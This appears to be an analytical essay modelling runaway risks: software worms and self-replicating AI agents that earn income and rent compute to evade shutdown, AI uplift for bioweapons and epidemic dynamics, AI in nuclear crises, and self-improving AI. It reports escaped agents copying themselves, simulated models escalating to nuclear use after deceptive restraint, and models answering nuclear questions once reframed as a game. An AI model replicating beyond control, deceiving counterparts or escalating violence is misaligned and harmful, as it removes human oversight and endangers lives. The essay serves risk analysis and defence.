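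Evidence of successful attacks came a few days later. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting the flaws. But the next day, Alspach (2026) wrote in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the extent was unclear and the feared mass exploitation had not happened.

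The attacks did not grow the way a worm does. CrowdSec saw about 130 new attacking addresses a day from Friday 23 to Sunday 25 October, with no upward trend. Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that some attackers were trying to add servers to botnets, networks of hijacked computers under common control. If they had often succeeded, the captured servers could have joined the attacks, and the daily number of new addresses would probably have risen. This evidence is indirect, since CrowdSec's sensors cover only part of the internet. Another group's sensors recorded their busiest hour on 26 October, so interest in the flaws was not fading.

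Whittaker credits the confidential early fixes, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and luck. Experts told Greig that most of the public attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. An attack that works on one server may fail on another with different settings, so the variety of real servers slowed the attackers down. An adaptive worm or a more reliable attack program would be better at overcoming this variety. The security company Trail of Bits had already developed a more reliable program that worked on standard set-ups, according to its chief executive, but had not released it.

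The emergency continued into November. On 4 November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described a new attack that "ravages servers". A further flaw then reopened the same route into PHP, according to the title of *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). We can therefore say only that no mass exploitation had been reported up to late October.

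In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether this had been a real emergency or an overreaction. It is hard to tell because a quick, successful response leaves little damage to point to. The confidential fixes gave defenders time only because few attackers found the flaws during those months. As AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers are more likely to discover the same ones while defenders are still preparing.

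### Agents that pay for their own computers

A worm runs on stolen computing power. An AI agent that escaped its operators' control could also earn money and rent computers to run new copies of itself. Its reproduction number would depend on its income, its costs and how long each copy survived.

In an invented example, a copy costs $20 a day to run, earns $30 a day and needs $50 to set up another copy, so it can afford a new one every five days. If copies last an average of 20 days before someone shuts them down, each makes four more on average, and R is 4. If defenders cut the average survival to four days, R falls to 0.8 and the population dies out. Detection can therefore matter even when it never stops a copy from starting.

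Falling earnings would also limit growth, because more copies would be competing for the same work. A copy that earns $22.50 a day and lasts 20 days saves just enough to replace itself, so growth would stop. The existing copies would keep running, however, and could raise their income again through theft or fraud.

An agent that steals computing power avoids this limit, but few machines can run a capable model. In Guan and colleagues' network, only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs, and copies elsewhere relied on a model running on another machine. Defenders who secured the GPU machines first could weaken the rest of the outbreak. The most capable models need far more hardware than a single GPU, and a data centre is more likely to notice unauthorised software on a customer's machines.

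Other AI agents and ordinary criminals would compete for the same machines and income. This competition could keep any one population small, but it would help the owner of an infected computer less, because a rival that removes one intruder may take its place.

Deleting most of the copies would not be enough to stop the spread. In the example with R at 4, the population doubles about every four and a half days. If defenders deleted 99% of the copies and changed nothing else, the population would return to its earlier size in about a month.

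An AI company also cannot switch off every agent. OpenAI owned or controlled the systems that ran the agents on its message boards, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Guan and colleagues used a downloadable model for this reason, and they point out that even perfect controls by AI companies would not have affected their worm.

Making a copy is no longer the main obstacle to spreading. In Guan and colleagues' test, the worm started a working copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. It used special tools the researchers had built, because the model kept making errors when installing the software unaided. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm set up both a new copy and the language model that directs the copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

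Earlier benchmarks tested whether agents could obtain computing power, copy themselves and keep their access. Guan and colleagues see the results as evidence of an emerging ability, and cite work in which even leading models had trouble installing everything a copy needed. The cited benchmarks date from 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. Neither those benchmarks nor the worm test shows whether an agent could earn a steady income while people were trying to shut it down.

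### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). The swarm would be a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

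Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that Amodei thought this might happen unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. His warning covers March to September 2027, so a quiet end to 2026 would not prove it wrong.

Sabin (2026) reported a few days later, in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that security experts doubted such a takeover was feasible. The PHP emergency gives their doubts some support. Attackers knew of flaws in software behind most websites, but could not quickly turn them into an attack that worked everywhere. A takeover of the entire internet would also have to reach phones, home routers, company networks and data centres, which run different software and have different owners. Guan and colleagues' worm failed to copy itself to more than a third of a small network that had almost no defences.

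A botnet would also limit its own spread if it disabled large parts of the internet, because its copies would be cut off from each other and from new targets. Defenders could keep distributing patches and coordinating their response if it left the internet working. Owners can also disconnect their machines, as the Japanese banks did, although hospitals and power companies may find that harder.

The doubts about persistence are weaker. A botnet can last for years without taking over the internet, as long as it infects machines at least as fast as people clean them. An adaptive worm would persist more easily because patching one flaw would not stop it, and agents that already copy each other's cheating could spread new methods quickly. A botnet that held even 5% of machines could do serious damage for as long as it lasted.

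The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out before the summer's incidents, found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Veiga notes that the report called the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous". Models have improved since, and agents that learned to improve themselves could exceed the limits that current tests measure.

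Defenders can use the same technology. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting AI to find weaknesses in an organisation's own systems, check whether a patch works and help install it sooner. But finding more flaws won't help if nobody has time to fix them. Whittaker writes that the PHP Foundation told Reuters bug reports were rising while its number of contributors stayed about the same.

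## Would a pandemic started with AI's help stop by itself?

Like a computer worm, a contagious disease slows as it runs short of hosts it can infect. But people are harder to protect than computers. A computer's owner can often install a patch in minutes, while the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine reached the public in December 2020, almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

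### What AI adds to the danger

Few people know how to make a dangerous pathogen. AI might let people without that expertise make one, or help experts make something worse than existing diseases. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) warns that capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

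Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 separates two levels of help. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the first level, but judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the second. It rated the remaining risk at the first level as "low, but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

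That judgement is based partly on what experts found when they tried the model. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, and no expert has yet rated any model as highly as they would a world-leading specialist. The model sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, so the people who need the most help are the most likely to be misled.

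Its successor did somewhat better in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new model falls short of the second level, but asks what score would have counted as reaching it.

AI helps novices more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, note that untrained people often lack skill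 more than knowledge.

The need for hands-on skill may protect us less than these results suggest. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this protection and create a false sense of security. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

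Kaelber (2026) argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot invent entirely new ones or remove the need for specialised supplies. Kaelber concludes that the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics. If so, the standard model of epidemics should describe how such an outbreak would spread.

### Why immunity comes too late

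The standard model divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those who have it now, and those who have recovered and are immune. At the start everyone is susceptible, and each case infects R₀ others on average. As the susceptible share s falls, more contacts are with people who cannot catch the disease, and the reproduction number drops to

R = R₀ × s.

An epidemic stops growing and starts to shrink when R falls to 1, which happens once the share of people who are no longer susceptible reaches 1 − 1/R₀, the herd immunity threshold. If R₀ is 2, the threshold is 50%.

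An unchecked outbreak continues well past this point, as in the first section's example with 1,000 targets. The last row of the table comes from the equation that gave the reach of an outbreak among AI agents, with R₀ in place of β.

| R₀ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected by the time growth turns | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Infected at once, at the peak | 6% | 15% | 30% | 48% |
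| Infected by the end | 58% | 80% | 94% | 99% |

In a country of 60 million people, an epidemic with an R₀ of 2 starts to shrink after 30 million infections, but about 18 million more people catch the disease before it ends. If the disease kills 1% of those it infects, these later infections cause about 180,000 deaths.

In real populations, people with many contacts tend to catch a disease early, and once they are immune it spreads less easily, so the threshold and the final total are usually lower than in the table. But immunity can also fade, or protect poorly against a new variant. In the Brazilian city of Manaus, researchers estimated from antibodies in donated blood that about three quarters of people had caught COVID-19 by October 2020, though other researchers think that figure is too high. The city still had a second wave in January 2021, which was deadlier than the first.

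### How quickly people react

Most outbreaks don't spread unchecked, because people who hear of deaths nearby start to avoid each other, and governments close schools and workplaces. Both reactions lower R, the average number of people each case infects, long before immunity does. They also weaken as cases fall and people relax, so outbreaks often come in several waves rather than a single peak.

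Britain's first wave shows how long the steps from warning to effect can take.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
| 30 January 2020 | It declares an international emergency |
| 16 March | The British government advises people to avoid non-essential contact |
| 23 March | It announces a lockdown |
| 8 April | Daily deaths peak |
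| 8 December | The vaccination campaign begins |

The lockdown came 53 days after the declaration of an emergency, and deaths kept rising for another 16 days, because people who die of COVID-19 usually die weeks after catching it. In mid-March, infections were doubling every three or four days. At that pace, a week's delay means three to five times as many people infected.

Britain's official Covid inquiry concluded in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. If infections had doubled steadily until the lockdown, the reduction would have been larger, at 70% to 80%. The inquiry's figure is probably lower because many people had reduced their contacts before the law required it.

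Agreeing in advance on what should prompt action would save some of this time. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) calls for clear triggers that take effect before a crisis. They would work like a market's circuit breaker, although a false alarm that closes a country's schools does far more harm than one that pauses trading for five seconds. Triggers also depend on early detection, and Harvard's Belfer Center describes US outbreak detection as "too reactive".

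Vaccines can end an epidemic without most people having to catch the disease. If R₀ is 3 and a vaccine blocks 90% of infections, vaccinating 74% of people brings R down to 1. But an outbreak that doubles every three days grows from 100 infections to 10 million in 50 days. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days, a target several governments have endorsed, would arrive too late unless other measures had slowed the spread.

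### When hospitals and supplies fail

Even as infections level off, the number of deaths per infection can keep rising because hospitals run out of beds. Suppose R₀ is 2 and one infected person in 20 needs a hospital bed. At the peak, when 15% of people are infected, almost eight in every 1,000 people would need a bed. Britain has two or three beds per 1,000 people, so even if every bed were free, only about a third of these patients would get one.

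Suppose also that a fifth of the patients who get a bed die, as do half of those who don't. The disease then kills 1% of the people it infects if there are enough beds, and 2% if there are beds for only a third of the patients who need one. Measures that spread infections over a longer period can therefore save lives even if they don't reduce the total number of infections.

Supply shortages have a similar effect. Hospitals in Manaus ran out of oxygen during the second wave, and patients suffocated who would probably have survived a few weeks earlier.

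Overload can also speed up the spread. Health workers can trace the contacts of 50 cases a day and ask them to stay at home, but they may have to give up at 5,000. If tracing was keeping R below 1, the outbreak starts to grow again when it is hardest to stop. The response weakens further as nurses and laboratory staff fall ill.

### Silent spread and simultaneous outbreaks

The SARS outbreak of 2003 ended after about 8,000 cases without a vaccine. Patients were most infectious once they were clearly ill, so doctors could find and isolate them before they infected many others. COVID-19 often spread from people who felt well, and the same approach failed in most countries.

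The longer people carry an infection before showing symptoms, the later doctors notice the outbreak. If infections double every three days, two more weeks without symptoms leave about 25 times as many people infected when doctors first notice. HIV is an extreme example because it takes about ten years on average to cause AIDS. It had circulated for decades when doctors first described AIDS in 1981. HIV also spread slowly, which gave people time to change their behaviour, but tens of millions have still died.

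Testing people who feel well shortens the silent period. So does monitoring sewage, which can reveal an infection before any patient sees a doctor.

In the standard epidemic model, starting in several places at once would not change the total number of infections. Sixteen equal outbreaks would be only four doublings ahead of one, or 12 days if infections double every three days. Simultaneous outbreaks would do more harm by depriving countries of the warning they get from each other. Italy locked down two weeks before Britain, and British officials could see Italy's hospitals filling up. If every country had its first cases in the same week, none could learn from another or spare staff and equipment for its neighbours.

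### Would anyone know that AI had helped?

Investigators would have to establish whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, then who caused it, and then whether AI had made a difference. Even the first step can be too hard. Almost seven years after COVID-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin.

A deliberate outbreak can look like an ordinary one. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately infected 751 people with salmonella. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the real cause became known only a year later, after the group's leader publicly accused former followers.

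AI leaves no distinctive mark on a disease, so evidence of its role would probably have to come from computers or confessions. AI companies can sometimes find misuse in their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that might have contributed to weapons. But vaccine research can look much like weapons research, as the company stressed in remarks reported in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. A company may also have deleted its records or be reluctant to admit its part, and if the attacker used a downloaded model, the company never had records of that use.

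Most of the response to an outbreak, including treating patients and developing a vaccine, could go ahead without knowing who caused it. Identifying the attacker matters more for preventing a second attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution as a form of deterrence, and an attacker who expects to stay unknown has less to fear.

A second attack could easily come before investigators trace the first. The anthrax letters of 2001 went out in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October. Doctors diagnosed the first victim on 4 October, and the US health secretary initially suggested that the man might have caught anthrax by drinking from a stream. Officials had not yet traced the illness to the letters when the second batch went out. The FBI publicly identified its suspect almost seven years later.

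After an attack with a contagious disease, a second attack would reach hospitals already short of beds and staff. If it used a different disease, immunity to the first would probably give no protection. An outbreak whose cause was never established would also be a weak warning about AI, since governments could respond by preparing for pandemics without changing AI policy.

### Extinction, or the collapse of services

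A single pandemic is unlikely to kill everyone. Suppose R₀ is 3 and the disease kills half of those it infects, which is far deadlier than COVID-19. An unchecked outbreak would kill 47% of humanity, and more than four billion people would survive. Even if every infection were fatal, about 6% of people, or almost 500 million, would escape infection in the model.

Some of the 6% who escaped the first wave would be on islands or in remote places that could cut off contact, and others would have changed their behaviour. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat reaching the last survivors as a separate phase of an extinction, with its own obstacles. The 6% would not necessarily stay safe, however, because a disease that persisted in animals could infect them later.

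European societies survived the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's population within a few years. But most Europeans then lived close to where their food grew. A modern city depends on daily deliveries and on water plants that need electricity, chemicals and trained staff. If 30% of a plant's workers are ill and 30% of the rest stay home out of fear, it has to run with about half. Failures can then spread between services that depend on each other, as they do between power and communication networks.

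The Indigenous peoples of the Americas suffered something closer to this after 1492. Their numbers fell by perhaps 90% over a century and a half, as repeated epidemics combined with war, forced labour and hunger. Historians cannot fully separate these causes, since people too ill to farm went hungry and hungry people were more likely to die of disease.

COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet power, water and food supplies kept working in most places. This is only limited reassurance, because COVID-19 killed less than 1% of the people it infected in most countries, and most essential workers kept going to work. Nobody knows how many would keep going if a disease killed one in three. Sienicki and Sienicki's equation includes this uncertainty in Q, the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss after a catastrophe.

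Governments can raise that chance without knowing which disease will come or who might cause it. Good masks protect against almost anything that spreads through the air, and a stockpile for the people who run water plants, power stations and food depots would give them reason to believe they could work safely.

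## Could AI turn a military crisis into a runaway war?

In a military crisis, unlike a pandemic, both sides make plans. A step one government takes to defend itself can look to the other like preparation for an attack. The other then takes its own precautions, which alarm the first.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, described this loop with two equations. If x and y are the levels of armament of two rival countries, they change over time as

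dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country arms in response to the other's weapons. The restraining terms a and b measure how much each country slows down because of the cost of its own weapons and its people's fatigue with paying for them. The terms g and h stand for grievances that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

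The race settles if ab, the product of the restraining terms, is greater than kl, the product of the reaction terms. If x rises by 1 and stays there, y eventually rises by l/b, which raises x by a further kl/(ab). That last quantity acts as the loop's reproduction number, and it is below 1 whenever ab is greater than kl.

The figures in the table come from applying the equations in one-year steps. Both countries start unarmed, with grievances of 5 and restraining terms of 0.5, so ab is 0.25. The race settles when the reaction terms are 0.4, which makes kl 0.16, but not when they are 0.6, which makes kl 0.36.

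| Each country's arms after year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (reaction 0.4) | 0 | 5 | 9.5 | 20 | 33 | 44 | 48 |
| Unstable (reaction 0.6) | 0 | 5 | 10.5 | 31 | 80 | 286 | 822 |

The stable race levels off at 50, but for the first two years it is hard to tell apart from the unstable one. One country can make the unstable race settle on its own by halving its reaction term to 0.3, which lowers kl to 0.18. However, that country ends up with 57 units of arms against its rival's 79, which helps explain why governments hesitate to go first.

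Richardson said that the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. They leave out strategy, bargaining and fear of retaliation. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended with a bargain. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. A rival's weapons can also make a government more cautious. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, but the two nuclear-armed countries agreed to a ceasefire within days. The equations help to separate the ways AI could make a war more likely, though they can't predict one.

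### How AI could strengthen the loop

AI could make a stable crisis unstable by speeding up each side's reactions without speeding up restraint. Increasing the reaction terms in the table's stable race by half, with no change in restraint, makes it unstable. If AI instead made reactions and restraint both ten times faster, ab and kl would each grow a hundredfold, and the race would stay stable. But restraint would probably lag behind, because budgets, public opinion and diplomacy all work at a human pace.

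Speed also leaves governments less time to respond in a crisis that is already unstable. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other was attacking.

Mistakes are harder to catch at that pace. On the first day of its 2026 war with Iran, the US military struck 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, an AI command system, according to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026). Checking those targets one at a time over 24 hours would have left about 86 seconds for each, though in practice many people share the work and can prepare some of it in advance. One strike hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The likely cause was outdated data,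 and Maven's role is still in question.

Another error nearly caused a clash with China. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Military planes were already in the air when officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

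Warning systems normally guard against such errors by comparing independent sources, such as a satellite and a radar. But if the same AI model interprets the data from both, one flaw in the model could produce matching false alarms. If two rivals used models with the same flaw, each could mistake the same harmless event for an attack by the other.

AI could also increase the pressure to strike first. Suppose a leader counts peace as no loss, suffering a surprise attack as a loss of 100, and attacking first as a loss of 90, because the enemy would still retaliate. Attacking first looks better only if the leader thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 90%. If AI could locate most of the enemy's hidden missiles, the loss from attacking first might fall to 40, and the threshold would fall to 40%. The enemy's leaders can do the same calculation, which gives them a reason to attack sooner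 too.

Some governments may want to automate their replies to attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments, as described in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A rival may doubt that a president would order a suicidal retaliation, but it can't count on that reluctance if a program controls the reply. Reducing human control also makes a false alarm more dangerous. If both sides automated their replies, an accident could lead to a reply and a counter-reply before anyone had judged whether the first event was an attack.

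### How AI could calm a crisis

Better information would weaken the reactions, because a government that can tell a rival's exercise from an invasion has less reason to mobilise. Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missile launches, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how they process, verify and present what they find.

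AI could also give leaders more time to think. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If detecting and assessing a launch takes ten minutes, and AI cuts that to two, leaders gain eight minutes to confer and look for other evidence. But a government could use the same eight minutes to launch sooner, and its rival could not tell which it had chosen.

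Reliable communication lets a government explain an accident before the other side responds to it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving advanced AI and to hold regular talks about its risks. The arrangement has no enforcement or verification. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares it to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. An explanation helps only if the other government believes it, which may be hardest during a crisis.

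### What language models do in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the roles of military and political leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated at first, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks.

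Payne ran a more detailed simulation with three later models. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that player knew it was an accident.

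The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use against military forces in a limited area, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
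| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The right-hand column covers three cases, and a model deliberately chose full nuclear war in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme step, close enough to the top of the escalation ladder that a simulated accident raised it to full nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2's early restraint also misled its opponents. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign moments after Gemini predicted it would stay below the nuclear threshold.

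The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but even when losing, they never used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. Models that behave this way might slow a conflict down, but they could not have ended the Cuban Missile Crisis as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, through mutual concessions.

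Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders face the deaths of millions, unlike players in a game. People have used nuclear weapons in some war games, so a fairer test would put human players in the same simulation. All 21 games also ended with a winner, whereas a real nuclear war might not have one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single recommendations instead of a long game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and the models gave about 380,000 answers to different versions of them. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. These were mostly threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

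Small risks add up over a long crisis. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be 26% over 16 decisions, roughly the average length of Payne's games. Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons far more often than that, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gap between the two experiments. They used different models, and a game against an opponent may provoke more escalation than a single question.

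The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. An officer who asked once could get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The experiment can't show whether that reflects sound judgement about North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training data.

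The language a model reasons in can also affect its decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each made one decision after nine scripted rounds of escalation. Jensen and colleagues note that some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so the threat of nuclear retaliation could not restrain it. Several models also refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use but took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game, so refusals are a weak safeguard.

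In three scenarios in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models escalated far less than Payne found, choosing to do so in only one of more than 700 valid decisions. They generally preferred to negotiate when they stood to gain and to choose a middle option called "match" when they faced a loss. But two sides that always match each other will not calm a crisis, and an accident by either one could move both to a higher level.

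None of these experiments gave a model real authority, and all the models are at least a generation old. Jensen and colleagues expect language models to influence nuclear decisions mainly through the assessments and options that reach leaders. If so, a model could do harm without recommending a nuclear strike, for example by describing an accident as an attack.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors. He judged it false and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

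Petrov later said he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. His pause stopped the loop at its first step, where a false signal leads to a military response. We can't know whether it prevented a war, because senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide how to respond and might have shared his doubts.

Like a pause in market trading, the delay helped because better evidence could arrive in time. Ground radar would have picked up real missiles within minutes. Waiting was also fairly safe, since five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. A country that expected to lose its whole arsenal in a first strike would find it much harder to wait.

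AI might have recognised the sunlight sooner by comparing the satellite data with the radar. It might instead have reported an attack with high confidence and given Petrov no reason to doubt it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. People also tend to overlook problems that an automated system hasn't flagged, which is known as automation bias.

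### What governments promise about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The United States and China said so jointly in 2024. But Perry World House points out that governments have not yet formally ruled out letting AI make launch decisions.

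A promise that humans will make the final decision doesn't prevent them from acting on false information. Humans were in charge throughout the incident with the Chinese ship, and they still sent planes because of a false report. In 2022, the US government addressed part of this problem by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. But a person in the loop can still approve whatever the system reports.

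The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. These could include requiring confirmation from two sensors whose data do not pass through the same AI model, and protecting officers who delay a warning because they doubt it, as Petrov did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed country review its systems for the new risks from AI.

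### When the weapons run out

Even an uncontrolled nuclear war would eventually stop for lack of weapons, whether or not anyone agreed to peace. The nuclear-armed states have roughly 12,000 warheads, many of them in storage, and an all-out exchange could within hours use up or destroy most of those that are ready to fire.

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, ruining harvests in countries far from the fighting. Climate and crop models published in 2022 suggest that famine could kill more than five billion people after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after a large one between India and Pakistan. Researchers dispute how much smoke would rise that high, and less smoke could mean far fewer deaths. But the world's grain stocks cover only about four months of normal consumption,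 so even two poor harvests in a row could cause widespread hunger.

Reducing the number of weapons lowers the maximum damage even if every warning system and human check fails. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China is expanding its arsenal, and France announced plans in March to enlarge its own.

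## Would self-improving AI run away, and would we see it coming?

AI research produces more capable AI, which can then do more research. Unlike a nuclear war, which would stop when the warheads ran out, this loop has no stock to use up. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and called its possible result an "intelligence explosion". Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make.

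### How long each doubling takes

Software ability here means how much useful work an AI system gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. The number r is how many times software ability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling that effort makes the software four times as able, while if r is 0.5, it makes the software only 1.41 times as able.

Suppose that computing power stays fixed and that AI does all the research. Software ability is then proportional to Eʳ, where E is the total effort so far, so doubling the ability means multiplying E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the AI doing that work is also twice as able as it was one doubling earlier, so it works twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

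2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The table applies this to a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Length compared with the last doubling | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 12 months | 8 years | 256 years | about 510 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
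| 2 | 0.71 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 20 months |

An r of 1 is a threshold, like a reproduction number of 1, except that progress below it slows down but doesn't stop. Above it, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into a finite period. For r = 2, the formula predicts infinite ability after 20.5 months, which is impossible. Easy discoveries would run out and r would fall, so even a runaway process would eventually level off. But ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as able, and people might lose control well before it levelled off.

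### Is r above 1?

Nobody can measure r directly for AI research as a whole. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used the history of particular kinds of software to estimate r for each, and got about 0.8 for chess programs and about 1.4 for image recognition. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI in general, with a middle value of 1.2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of exceeding 1.

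Past progress is an imperfect guide to r because the supply of chips for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. If the additional chips caused some of that progress, r with computing power fixed is lower than the historical record suggests.

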